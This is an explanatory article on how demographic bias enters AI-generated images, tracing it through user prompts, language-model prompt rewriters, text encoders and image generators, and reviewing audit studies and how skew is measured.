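# Where Bias in AI-Generated Images Comes From: The Prompt, the Language Model and the Image Model

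## How a request becomes a picture, and where bias can enter

A text-to-image system produces a picture to match a written description. Realistic systems became available to the public in 2022. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone now produce 4 billion images a week. When a description mentions a person without saying who, the system has to supply a gender, an apparent age and an ethnicity. Traits that the text leaves open are called unspecified attributes. Auditors have repeatedly found that image systems fill them in unevenly, showing too many men among one kind of person and too many young white women among another.

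In many products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before an image model generates the picture, which makes it harder to tell where any bias in the picture came from.

Suppose that in late 2023 a user typed "a typical librarian", an occupation researchers have used to audit this system, into ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just connected to the image model DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote the text that DALL·E 3 received in place of the user's words, and OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 to turn vague requests into detailed ones. A system in which a language model writes the text that a separate image generator draws is called a chained pipeline. The language model is the rewriter, and its text is the rewritten prompt, which the user often does not see. For the librarian, the rewritten prompt might be: "A woman in her fifties with grey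 hair and reading glasses, wearing a cardigan, shelving books in a wood-panelled library, soft afternoon light."

The image generator takes over from there. Its first part, the text encoder, converts the rewritten prompt into embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of the text. Its second part, the denoising network, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, with the embeddings steering every step, until a picture is left. In symbols:

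- *u* is the user's request and *s* the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model
- *r* ~ *R*(*r* | *u*, *s*) is the rewritten prompt
- *e* = *f*(*r*) is the embedding
- *x* = *G*(*e*, noise) is the image

*R* is a probability distribution because the same request can yield a different rewritten prompt each time. The encoder *f* always gives the same numbers for the same text. *G* is the denoising network, which can produce many different faces from one rewritten prompt because it uses fresh noise each time. Together, *f* and *G* make up the image generator.

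A stereotype can enter at any of these steps. A user who writes "typical" is in effect asking for one. The rewriter in the example added a gender and an age to a request that had neither. Even if it had left them out, the cardigan and the reading glasses might have made an older woman more likely. The encoder may give "librarian" an embedding closer to "woman" than to "man". The denoising network must draw a face even when the text doesn't describe it. The image generator's default rate for a group is how often it draws that group in such cases.

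Developers also use these steps to reduce bias. OpenAI found that the people in pictures from an early trial of DALL·E 3 were mostly white, young and female, so it tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe a wider range of people. The Decoder published part of the system prompt, which includes an instruction that people of a given occupation should not all have the same gender or race. OpenAI warned at the time that automatic rewriting could change the meaning of a user's prompt and introduce new biases.

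### Four designs

Some systems have no rewriter. Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model from Stability AI, uses the user's words unchanged, so *r* = *u*. Its text encoder is an older type called CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions and cannot hold a conversation or follow instructions.

Newer models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 replace the encoder with a language model. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) write this step as *e* = *f*(*u*; *s*). The language model *f* processes the request *u* together with a system prompt *s* and passes an embedding *e*, which consists of numbers rather than words, to the part that draws the image. The system prompt may shift the embedding toward "woman", but there is no rewritten prompt in which an auditor could look for the word.

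A unified model uses a single network for both text and images. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation this way, as an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT, and contrasted it with DALL·E. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. The request and the picture pass through the same network, and there may be no point where one stage ends and the next begins.

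Researchers have audited the fourth design, the chained pipeline of ChatGPT and DALL·E 3, more closely than the others, but it is no longer in use. Notebookcheck reports that on 12 May 2026 OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI still chains models, according to its developer documentation of November 2026. When a general GPT model receives a request for an image, it automatically revises the prompt before a GPT Image model draws the picture, and the software can retrieve the new text from a field named "revised_prompt". Developers can skip this revision by calling the image model directly, though OpenAI notes that its newest image models also do some planning before they render.

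The type of network at the end of this chain is less clear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes training data and safety filters in general terms but leaves out the architecture. (It also reports safety tests in nine policy categories, from sexual content to extremism, but no tests of how the model represents different groups of people.) Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes the Nano Banana models as Gemini's "native image generation", which is consistent with a unified model. A chained pipeline may well combine the designs by using a unified model as its second link.

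### Skew, and what to measure it against

Skew is the distance between the mix of people in a set of images and a reference distribution, the mix that the analyst takes as the standard. With two groups it takes one subtraction. If 70% of the pictures show women and the reference is 50%, the skew is 20 percentage points. With more groups, a common measure is

skew = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* is the share of group *i* in the images and *qᵢ* its share in the reference. The result is the smallest fraction of the images that would have to show someone from another group for the two mixes to match.

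The measured skew then depends on the choice of *q*. The simplest choice is equal shares for all groups, which Park and colleagues use, as do Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. Another is each group's share of the real workforce. In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues generated 100 images with DALL·E 3 for each of 28 prompts and compared the results with published statistics. Men made up 52.5% of the construction workers in the images. That is a skew of 2.5 points from equal shares, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of 100, but a skew of 41.3 points from the workforce figure they used, 93.8% men.

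The choice of standard can also reverse the direction of the bias. In the same data, men made up 39.4% of the nurses, which is less than an equal share but more than three times their share of the nursing workforce (12.1%).

Comparing the images with a real population also requires choosing a place. White people appeared in 47% of all the images that Cordero and colleagues made, using prompts that named no country. The researchers put the white share of the population at 60–72% in the United States and about 15% worldwide, so the images show too few white people by the US figure and far too many by the world figure. OpenAI conceded that the defaults it chose for DALL·E 3 might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture".

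The third possible reference is the training data. Suppose that 90% of the training pictures with "construction worker" in the caption show men. A generator that draws men 99% of the time has exaggerated that imbalance, whatever the share of men in the actual workforce. Comparing a model's output with its training data therefore shows whether it amplifies a stereotype or merely repeats it. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for a commercial product, because they cannot count the training pictures. It also suits a chained pipeline poorly, because the training pictures are a standard only for the image generator, and the rewriter learned from text.

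None of the three references is neutral. Someone who wants pictures to widen people's idea of who builds houses will want equal shares, while someone illustrating a report on the building trade may want shares that match the workforce. A figure for skew is close to meaningless without the reference it was measured against.

### Deciding who is in the picture

Before any subtraction, someone has to sort the figures in the images into groups. In Weinmann and colleagues' gender counts, the first author labelled every picture "woman" or "man", and the second author independently repeated a fifth of them and agreed each time. In the study by Cordero and colleagues, a single researcher labelled all 2,800 images by gender and race, and the team dropped from the gender analysis the few images where the labeller could not determine gender. Park and colleagues had 10,240 images from each of eight models,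 too many to label by hand, so they had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) answer questions about each one. They then compared its answers with those of two other models and found high agreement.

Such codes record appearance, because the person in the picture does not exist and has no identity that a coder could get right or wrong. Agreement between coders means only that they apply the same conventions, such as taking long hair as a sign of a woman. Weinmann and colleagues used two gender categories because they judged that classifying a person as trans or non-binary by sight would hardly be feasible. Ethnicity is even harder to code, since "Latin", "Middle Eastern" and "white" overlap in looks and people of mixed ancestry fit none of the categories well. Coders also have to guess which age bracket a person appears to belong to.

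Consistent classifier errors can also make a balanced set of pictures appear skewed. Suppose most viewers would call half the pictures women and half men, but a classifier labels 10% of the women as men and only 2% of the men as women. It will label 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 46% of the pictures as women. Three classifiers with similar training could all make that mistake, so their agreement would not show that the figure is correct.

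Counting the men and women in pictures also leaves out how the system portrays them. Weinmann and colleagues made another 768 pictures with the prompts "man" and "woman" and measured faces in them. Women's heads tilted sideways more (7.7 degrees on average, against 5.6 for men) and their faces filled less of the frame. Earlier research had linked both features to low status. Both gaps were widest on DALL·E 3, although it came closest of the three platforms to showing equal numbers of men and women when the prompt asked simply for a "person".

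### What finished images can and cannot show

That headcount comes from the main part of the audit. In March and early April 2025, Weinmann and colleagues generated 1,344 images using DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing), Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1. They generated 576 of these with the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person", "… a competent person" or "… a warm person". The table gives the percentage of women, with each platform's figure based on 64 images.

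| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 48.4 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 73.4 |
| warm person | 45.3 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 71.4 |
| competent person | 28.1 | 0 | 42.2 | 23.4 |

The researchers had expected the plain prompt to produce more men than women, but it produced more women. Adding "warm" changed almost nothing, while adding "competent" reduced the number of women on Stable Diffusion XL from 56 in 64 pictures to none. Across the platforms, "competent" raised the proportion of men from 26.6% to 76.6%, which is a ninefold increase in the odds of getting a man but less than a threefold increase in the share. Results for a single platform and prompt need some caution because, with 64 pictures, chance alone can move an even split by about 12 points either way. Midjourney's 42.2% women is therefore compatible with either balance or a real shortage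 of women.

The paper is solid evidence that these platforms produced skewed pictures in the spring of 2025, but it only suggests possible causes, at different stages of the process. The bias may come from the training data, or from the request itself, since "color portrait" may be associated with pictures of women. The paper also suggests that developers may have overcorrected for earlier bias. It cites OpenAI's published countermeasures in support, but the surplus of women appeared on the other two platforms and not on OpenAI's.

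The images cannot settle it, and the notation makes plain why. In a chained pipeline the share of women is

P(woman | *u*, *s*) = Σ *R*(*r* | *u*, *s*) × P(woman | *r*)

summed over every rewritten prompt *r* that the rewriter might produce. An audit of finished pictures estimates the left-hand side, and endless combinations on the right give the same total. Take the 28% women among DALL·E 3's competent people. Perhaps the rewriter never mentioned gender and the image generator drew women 28% of the time. Or perhaps the rewriter wrote "woman" in 28% of its prompts and "man" in the rest, and the generator drew what the text specified. The pictures would look alike, yet rebalancing the generator's defaults would cure the first system and do nothing for the second.

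The near-even 48.4% for "person" is just as ambiguous. DALL·E 3 tended to draw women by default, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to counteract DALL·E 3's defaults. If Bing rewrote prompts in a similar way, the even split may be the result of two opposite skews cancelling out. Microsoft documents that a language model rewrites prompts for DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud service, but Weinmann and colleagues report no rewritten prompts, so we can't tell from their audit whether this happened in Bing.

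Stable Diffusion XL has no built-in prompt rewriter, so the 64 competent men it generated must come from the prompt's wording, the text encoder or the denoising network, unless the interface added words of its own. Comparing it with the other platforms does not narrow the cause further, because they differ in training data, encoder and network all at once. For a chained pipeline, the missing evidence is the rewritten prompt for each picture, which would let an auditor check whether the word "man" was already there.

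## The user's request: what it leaves open and what it implies

The user's request is the easiest stage to experiment on. If an auditor keeps the image model fixed and changes only the request, any difference between the two sets of pictures, beyond chance, is due to the wording. This works best on a system without a language model that rewrites the request, such as Stable Diffusion.

### What a request leaves open

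Nearly every request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the picture has to show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, gave the example of "a boss addressing workers". In English, the writer can omit the boss's gender, but a picture of the boss's face can hardly leave it out. They argued that a model is then likely to rely on correlations in its training data, so the boss will probably be a man.

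They described two ways of handling the gap. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the text, for example by showing the boss as a stick figure or from behind. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system produces a set of pictures showing many different bosses. The second approach is usually more practical, but it does little for someone who needs one picture for a slide, and the developer still has to decide what mix of people the set should contain.

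In October 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, tested how three systems fill in details that a prompt leaves open, using prompts like "portrait of a friendly person" that covered 16 pairs of opposite traits. All three annotators saw some sign of gender in at least 94% of each system's pictures, although asking for a portrait had ruled out most ways of hiding it. For a plain "portrait of a person", DALL·E 2 tended to draw men, while Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to draw women. Adding a trait word changed the mix. On Midjourney, "dominating" and "high-status" produced more men, and "powerless" and "friendly" more women. A link between "poor" and darker-skinned men was one of the few patterns that held across all three systems.

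An implied cue is a word that names no group but makes one more likely to appear in the picture. "Dominating" was an implied cue on Midjourney, and a word for an item of clothing, such as "blazer", can be one too.

### Rewording the request

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, measured how much phrasing matters when no word is meant as a cue. They put 20 occupations into five neutral templates, including "a photo of a…", "a headshot of a…" and "a person working as a…". They then made 20 pictures for each combination with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. DeepFace, an open-source face classifier, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The share was 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for XL and 70.1% for 3 Medium.

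Men made up 57.6% of the people drawn even across the ten occupations that have historically employed mostly women. About 82% of American social workers are women, but only 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 were. The default share of men also depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL, which drew the highest share of men of the four models here, drew mostly women when Weinmann and colleagues asked for a portrait of a person.

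To measure sensitivity to phrasing, Gupta and Brown took the standard deviation of the male percentage across the five templates for each occupation. The average rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.0 in both 2.1 and XL, and to 13.3 in 3 Medium. But with only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone produces a good deal of spread. Imagine a model that draws an occupation as 79% male however the request is phrased, which is about as far from an even split as the oldest and newest models were on average. Batches of 20 would still vary with a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 20), or about 9 points. The 9.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore barely distinguishable from noise, while the 13.3 probably includes some real sensitivity. (Gupta and Brown used the same 20 random seeds throughout, which may have made the noise smaller than this estimate.)

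Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, using one phrasing and 20 images for each of five occupations. About 70% of the people shown were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same occupations. They had chosen these five because Stable Diffusion's results for them were especially stereotyped, which gave GPT-image-1 an advantage. Because they used only one phrasing, the test can't show how much a different one would have changed the result. They call the comparison exploratory.

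Larger samples confirm that phrasing can matter a great deal. For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated 500 pictures for each phrasing. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

For some occupations, though, rewording the prompt seems to change almost nothing. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) used 1,656 prompts for 92 occupations. Some named only the occupation ("a photo of a nurse"), some added a fitting place and activity, and some added an unrelated one. In the 66,240 pictures from four models, 99% of the nurses were women on every model, and 94–100% of the mechanics were men. Changing the setting moved these figures by at most 8 points. The paper also reports that 93.3% of the links between occupations and visual features were stable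 across phrasings. But the average feature appeared in only about 1% of pictures, too few for a test to detect most changes, so the 93.3% is weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

In Stable Diffusion XL's images of nurses, Kolli and colleagues counted 99% women, while Gupta and Brown counted 60%. Phrasing is unlikely to explain the gap, since both studies used "a photo of a nurse" and Kolli and colleagues found that other wordings made no difference. The labelling may explain it. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which was trained mainly on real photographs. Kolli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, and they concede that its own associations with occupations could affect its labels. Both teams checked a sample of labels by hand and found good agreement. The 76.4% figure will remain quite uncertain until someone labels the same pictures both ways.

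### Searching for sentences that tilt the picture

Auditors who write their own test prompts find only the cues they think of. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automates the search, Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS). It looks for natural sentences that mention no gender but produce as many images of men, or of women, as possible.

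A language model, Mistral 7B, writes the sentences under instructions to avoid gender and gendered pronouns. It extends an opening such as "A photo of a person working as a" by one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step there are 100 candidate sentences. The program feeds each one to the image model along with ten partly denoised images, and a classifier estimates from the denoising network's internal activations whether a man or a woman is emerging. The program keeps the ten candidates with the highest scores, extends them and repeats, up to a limit of 20 tokens. The score of a sentence *s* is

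*J* = log P(*s*) + λ log [ (1/*K*) Σ P(*a* | *s*, noiseᵢ) ]

P(*s*) is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence, and including it favors natural wording. The second term averages the classifier's probability for the target gender *a* over *K* = 10 noise patterns, so that one unusual image doesn't determine the result. A larger λ gives the skew more weight relative to natural wording.

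The researchers removed sentences that revealed the gender, generated ten pictures from each remaining sentence, and labelled the pictures with a separate classifier. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with λ set to 100 for BGPS.

| How the sentences were written | Men, when seeking men | Women, when seeking women |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, no target | 69% | 27% |
| Language model told to bias the picture subtly | 85% | 46% |
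| BGPS | 91% | 66% |

A plain instruction achieved most of the effect for men, so the search mainly helped find sentences that produce women. When the researchers fixed the occupation, the search could also shift the images towards either men or women. For "librarian", BGPS found endings that gave 75% men and others that gave 75% women.

Among the sentences it found, a jazz musician holding a saxophone in front of a dimly lit stage was always a man, and a make-up artist applying foundation with a sponge was always a woman. But each sentence had at most ten pictures, and a sentence that really gives 75% men will produce ten men out of ten about one time in eighteen. In two nearly identical sentences, a medical professional in a lab coat was a man in 67% of pictures when holding a stethoscope and in 30% when holding a clipboard, but that difference could easily be chance in samples this small.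 The averages in the table are much more reliable because they come from far more pictures.

BGPS also exposed bias in models that other researchers had adjusted to reduce it. On one adjusted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, hand-written prompts about occupations produced 49% men, while BGPS sentences produced 76%. A developer who tests a fix only on prompts like "a photo of a doctor" may miss much of the remaining bias. Similarly, *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that some of the prompts found by its own automatic search were missed by OpenBias, a tool that has a language model propose likely biases for each prompt.

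About a sixth of the sentences behind the BGPS figures in the table revealed the gender and had to be removed, and one of the examples in the paper still contains "her". On the newer models Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers could test only one noise pattern per candidate, and BGPS did worse than telling the language model to write biased sentences. Because BGPS searches for extremes, it also doesn't show how often real users type such sentences.

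### The bias amplification paradox

Cues also appear in the captions that a model learns from, which makes it harder to tell whether the model exaggerates its training data. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification for an occupation as

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. If women are 25% of the engineers in training and 10% of those generated, *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points. A positive value means that the generated pictures are further from an even split.

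They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data are public, using 62 occupations. For each one, they compared the generated pictures with a random sample of 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned that occupation. Amplification averaged 12.57 points, which was puzzling because training is supposed to make a model reproduce its data.

Differences between the captions and the test prompts explained most of the result. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, and caption writers were more likely to mention it when it was unexpected. For example, captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

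Suppose the training data contain images of 100 female and 400 male mechanics, so that *T*, the percentage of women, is 20. Removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves 32 women and 280 men, and *T* drops to about 10. If the model draws 10% women, its measured amplification falls from 10 points to almost zero, although its pictures are the same. A user who types only "mechanic" has written a prompt like the remaining captions, which usually accompany pictures of men.

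Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. "President" in a caption might mean the head of a club or a company, whereas the model generated images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model's text embeddings to pick the 500 captions closest to each test prompt. Amplification shrank as the captions became more similar to the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
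|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without captions that give a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the test prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without those that give a gender | 4.35 |

With the original training captions as prompts, amplification was only 0.68 points. This figure understates the model's tendency to amplify bias, because some captions specified a gender and the model only had to follow it. For captions that didn't specify a gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

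People do type short requests, and the pictures they get are about 12.57 points more lopsided than the training pictures for the same occupation. The 4.35-point figure is a better estimate of what the model adds when prompts are worded like the training captions, though some of it may come from mismatches that the researchers did not remove. It also varies with the prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of…" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of…". A model with low amplification can still produce lopsided pictures if its training pictures were lopsided.

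Later work supports the link to training data but leaves room for other causes. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the apparent gender of people throughout a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures. A simple linear model based on how often each gender appeared alongside particular terms predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on those pictures. This correlation is strong, but it does not prove that the data caused the bias. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports tests on generators that take no prompt, so captions and prompts cannot differ. The share of pictures with a given attribute still shifted between training and output, so mismatched wording cannot be the only source of such shifts. The classifier may account for part of the shift, which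 was larger for attributes where many pictures fell near its dividing line. Stable Diffusion's text encoder may also carry biases from training data that OpenAI has not released.

### When grammar supplies a gender

The English word "guard" leaves the person's gender open, but the French word *sentinelle* is grammatically feminine even when the guard is a man. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested whether grammatical gender affects the generated images. They collected 200 nouns in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender contradicts the gender stereotype, such as *sentinelle* and the masculine German *Wildfang* ("tomboy"). They put each noun into four sentence templates, with English and Chinese translations for comparison, and generated 28,800 images with DALL·E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro.

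Prompts with masculine nouns produced 73% men, while their English translations produced 22%. The increase was statistically significant for all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns had a much smaller effect. The paper's headline comparison is 38% women with feminine nouns and 28% in English. However, the average gain across its 15 combinations was only 3 percentage points, and seven of the differences were significant.

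On DALL·E 3, the effect of feminine nouns reversed. German feminine nouns produced 25% women, compared with 53% for their English translations. The reversal may have arisen during prompt rewriting, if a rewriter like ChatGPT's first turned the German requests into new descriptions.

In the French templates, the article, the adjective and the participle also change with the noun's gender, from *d'un seul … engagé* to *d'une seule … engagée*. The experiment therefore measured the effect of gender marking across the whole sentence, which is also what a French-speaking user would type. Some of the translations are loose. For example, the French *commérage*, paired with "gossip", means the talk and not the person who spreads it. Such problems could change the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to explain a 51-point gap that appears in five languages. Someone writing in these languages may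 specify a gender without meaning to.

### What "the prompt caused it" can mean

If a user asks for "a male mechanic" and gets a man, the prompt caused the result in the ordinary sense. When the request leaves gender out, saying that the prompt caused the result can only mean that different words would have produced different pictures. That is often true, and useful to anyone who wants a different result. But leaving out gender favours neither men nor women, so the omission cannot explain why one gender appears more often. An implied cue does favour one gender, but only because the model has linked, for example, saxophones with men or sponges with women.

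The size of the effect also depends on the image model, so no single number describes how much bias the word "competent" contributes. In the audit by Weinmann and colleagues, adding "competent" lowered the share of women by over four times as many percentage points on Stable Diffusion XL as on DALL·E 3. In a chained pipeline, the user doesn't even control the wording that reaches the image generator, because the rewriter can drop the word or add details the user didn't request, such as a saxophone.

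## The rewriter: what a language model adds to the request

Most people type short requests, but image generators tend to draw better pictures from detailed ones, so developers insert a rewriter to supply the detail. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide to the rewriter for Google's Imagen models, gives the example of a request for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewriter turned this request into two different paragraphs, one for each picture. It added a bow tie, a swirling background, dramatic lighting and, in one paragraph, a "proud posture".

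The details a language model invents do little harm when the request is for a picture of a raccoon, but they can include a gender, an age and an ethnicity when the request is for a person.

OpenAI also used DALL·E 3's rewriter to enforce its rules and to correct the image generator's defaults. In one of its examples, the rewriter changed a request for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii to a request for "a political leader" on the same beach. When a user didn't specify a person's traits, the rewriter was meant to state them in the text so that they weren't left to the image generator. OpenAI calls this grounding.

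OpenAI compared six ways of setting this up. It tested the system prompt before and after tuning, each time with no second rewriting, a second rewriting by GPT-4, or a second rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Tuning the system prompt alone raised the score for the behaviour OpenAI wanted from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting added another 10 to 13 points, but OpenAI launched with the tuned prompt alone to keep the system simple and fast. The scores combine several tasks and are useful only for comparing the setups. OpenAI also measured which races and genders the rewriter added, but its system card gives no figures.

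Early versions of the rewriter sometimes added too much. In one case, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of potato kings ruling a potato kingdom.

### Who can read the rewritten prompt

In early 2024, programmers using DALL·E 3 through the API could read the rewritten prompt, but people using the regular interface could not, as Kayser-Bril noted in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. Jun, though, found in *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* that when she saved a picture from ChatGPT, the file name was the rewritten prompt.

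The table summarises what Microsoft, Google Cloud and OpenAI have documented for developers.

| Service | Can developers avoid the rewriter? | Can they read the rewritten prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Microsoft Azure (retired March 2026) | No | Yes |
| Google's Imagen 3 and 4 | Yes, but it is on by default | Only if the request has fewer than 30 words |
| OpenAI, through a general GPT model | Yes, by calling the image model directly | Yes |

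Calling OpenAI's image model directly also leaves an auditor without a revised prompt to examine, because GPT Image models do not return one, according to OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for developers. The auditor therefore can't read whatever planning the newest models do.

Google scheduled all Imagen models to shut down from as early as 17 August 2026 and told developers to move to its Gemini image models, according to its guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. Google's sample code for one of these models includes an option to return its "thoughts", the text it produces while working on a picture. In *Unable to check thoughts with gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the option failed when they requested only an image. Even when the option works, the text it returns may not be the description the model uses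 to make the picture.

### Stated attributes and implied cues

The simplest thing a rewriter adds is an attribute, such as the person's gender or age. Jun asked ChatGPT for "an image of a person" 120 times, in six languages, and 75% of the rewritten prompts gave the person a gender. Women appeared in 40% and men in 35%, a gap small enough to be chance. Across all her requests, including those for "a man" and "a woman", 35% of the prompts that described a woman called her young, 13% called her elderly and 7.7% middle-aged. The men's ages were more varied. A rewriter can therefore balance the genders and still favour young women.

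Kayser-Bril found a more puzzling addition while investigating image generators for AlgorithmWatch, which studies how algorithms affect society. Before the 2024 European election, AlgorithmWatch put the names of German candidates into four gender-neutral prompts, in English and German, and collected 8,700 pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL. One German prompt described Hannah Neumann giving a speech in front of a crowd. DALL·E 3's rewriter translated the sentence into English and replaced her name with "a blonde female politician".

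"Female" is a reasonable inference from "Hannah". "Politician" could be a guess from the speech, but the rewriter also called another candidate, Alexandra Geese, a politician when the prompt only described her dining with staff. Kayser-Bril suggests that the system drew on unspecified online sources, though the language model may have learned enough about both women in training. "Blonde" might also come from knowledge of the real person, or from a stereotype about German women. One prompt isn't enough to tell which, but repeating it with invented German names would help.

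Whatever its origin, "blonde" in the rewritten prompt states a hair colour and also makes the image more likely to show a white woman, without naming an ethnicity.

Some implied cues are much vaguer. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) describes how ChatGPT rewrote a request for a pope to specify a female pope and included the words "blending cultural influences". Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a Black pope instead of a woman. Peinl blames the phrase about culture, which seems plausible, although nobody tested the prompt without it. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) generated 20 pictures of poets from scenes that ChatGPT had written. The only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival". A search for words like "Black" or "Indian" would have missed that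 prompt.

An attribute stated in the prompt can also affect parts of the picture it doesn't describe. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred scenery behind him changed as well.

### What changes in translation

Jun asked for a man, a woman and a person in English, Korean, Mandarin, Burmese, Armenian and Zulu, making each request 20 times in each language. The rewritten prompts were always in English, but many reflected the language of the request. Requests in Burmese often produced descriptions of Burmese people. More than half of the prompts from Zulu requests mentioned an African person, compared with about 20% of those from English requests. But none of the prompts from Korean requests mentioned a Korean person.

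Jun suspects that the system passes on extra information about the language of the request. It may not need to, because the language model receives the request and can detect that it is in Zulu. Whether the result counts as bias depends on the reference distribution. A Zulu speaker may well want a picture of someone local, but a user who writes in Zulu as a second language gets pictures of people from a place the request did not mention.

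Translation can also remove information. A rewriter that turned the French *sentinelle* into "guard" would erase its grammatical gender. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, feminine German nouns produced fewer women on DALL·E 3 than their English translations did. Losing the gender can't explain that gap, because the German and English requests would then produce about the same share of women. If the rewriter caused the gap, it must also have added something, such as more men.

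### Instructions to diversify

The additions described so far may be by-products of asking a language model for detail, but others are made because the model is instructed to make them. DALL·E 3's system prompt required that for subjects such as professions, "gender and race are specified and in an unbiased way", according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*.

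AlgorithmWatch's seven-word request for an image of the politician Martin Häusling having dinner with staff shows the effect such an instruction can have. The rewritten prompt described a middle-aged Caucasian man seated at a large table with two women, one Middle Eastern and one Black, and two men, one Hispanic and one South Asian.

The people in this picture are diverse, but the white man is in charge and everyone else works for him. The rewriter had a real person's name to go on for the boss and could choose freely only for the staff, so the roles may be weak evidence of its defaults. Still, the example shows that an instruction to diversify can change who appears in a picture without changing who is in charge.

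According to Kayser-Bril's headline, such measures also make the biases worse. The investigation can't support that claim, because it did not compare pictures made with and without rewriting. AlgorithmWatch also chose not to count the ages, genders or races in its pictures, on the grounds that automated labels would add errors.

### The tone of the text

A rewriter can also change the mood of a request, and counting words for gender or ethnicity would miss this. Ferreira proposed using sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, to look for bias in the language model. If the model associates a group with conflict or failure, that group should appear more often in unhappy scenes.

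To test this, Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write short scenes about a pastor, a rapper, a judge and a poet without giving any demographic details. For each occupation, ten scenes were neutral overall and ten slightly negative. ChatGPT then turned every scene into a prompt for DALL·E 3, and Ferreira labelled the main figure in each of the 80 pictures.

Tone made little difference. The largest gap was among rappers, of whom two in ten were non-white in the neutral scenes and five in ten in the negative ones. Chance could easily produce that gap in such small samples. An earlier text-only trial had looked more worrying. When Ferreira asked ChatGPT-3.5 to assign demographic details, it made five of the ten pastors in negative scenes Black, but none in positive scenes. That difference disappeared with ChatGPT-4o.

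The rewriter may have hidden an effect of tone on the pictures. In one of the neutral scenes, a poet leaves a lecture unable to shake off a professor's criticism. ChatGPT's rewritten prompt replaces the lingering hurt with a "heated debate". The labels "neutral" and "negative" therefore describe the scenes before rewriting, and the prompts DALL·E 3 received may have differed less in tone, or in a different way. Ferreira set the tone by instruction and reports no sentiment scores for the rewritten prompts.

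Scoring them would turn the idea into a direct measure of the rewriter. If *S* is a sentiment score, *u* the request and *r* the rewritten prompt, then

Δ = *S*(*r*) − *S*(*u*)

is the change in tone. An auditor could submit pairs of requests that differ only in the group they name, such as "a Black pastor" and "a white pastor", and compare the average Δ. A lower average for one group would reveal a bias in the text before anyone drew a picture. The sentiment scorer would need testing first, since it could have learned the same associations.

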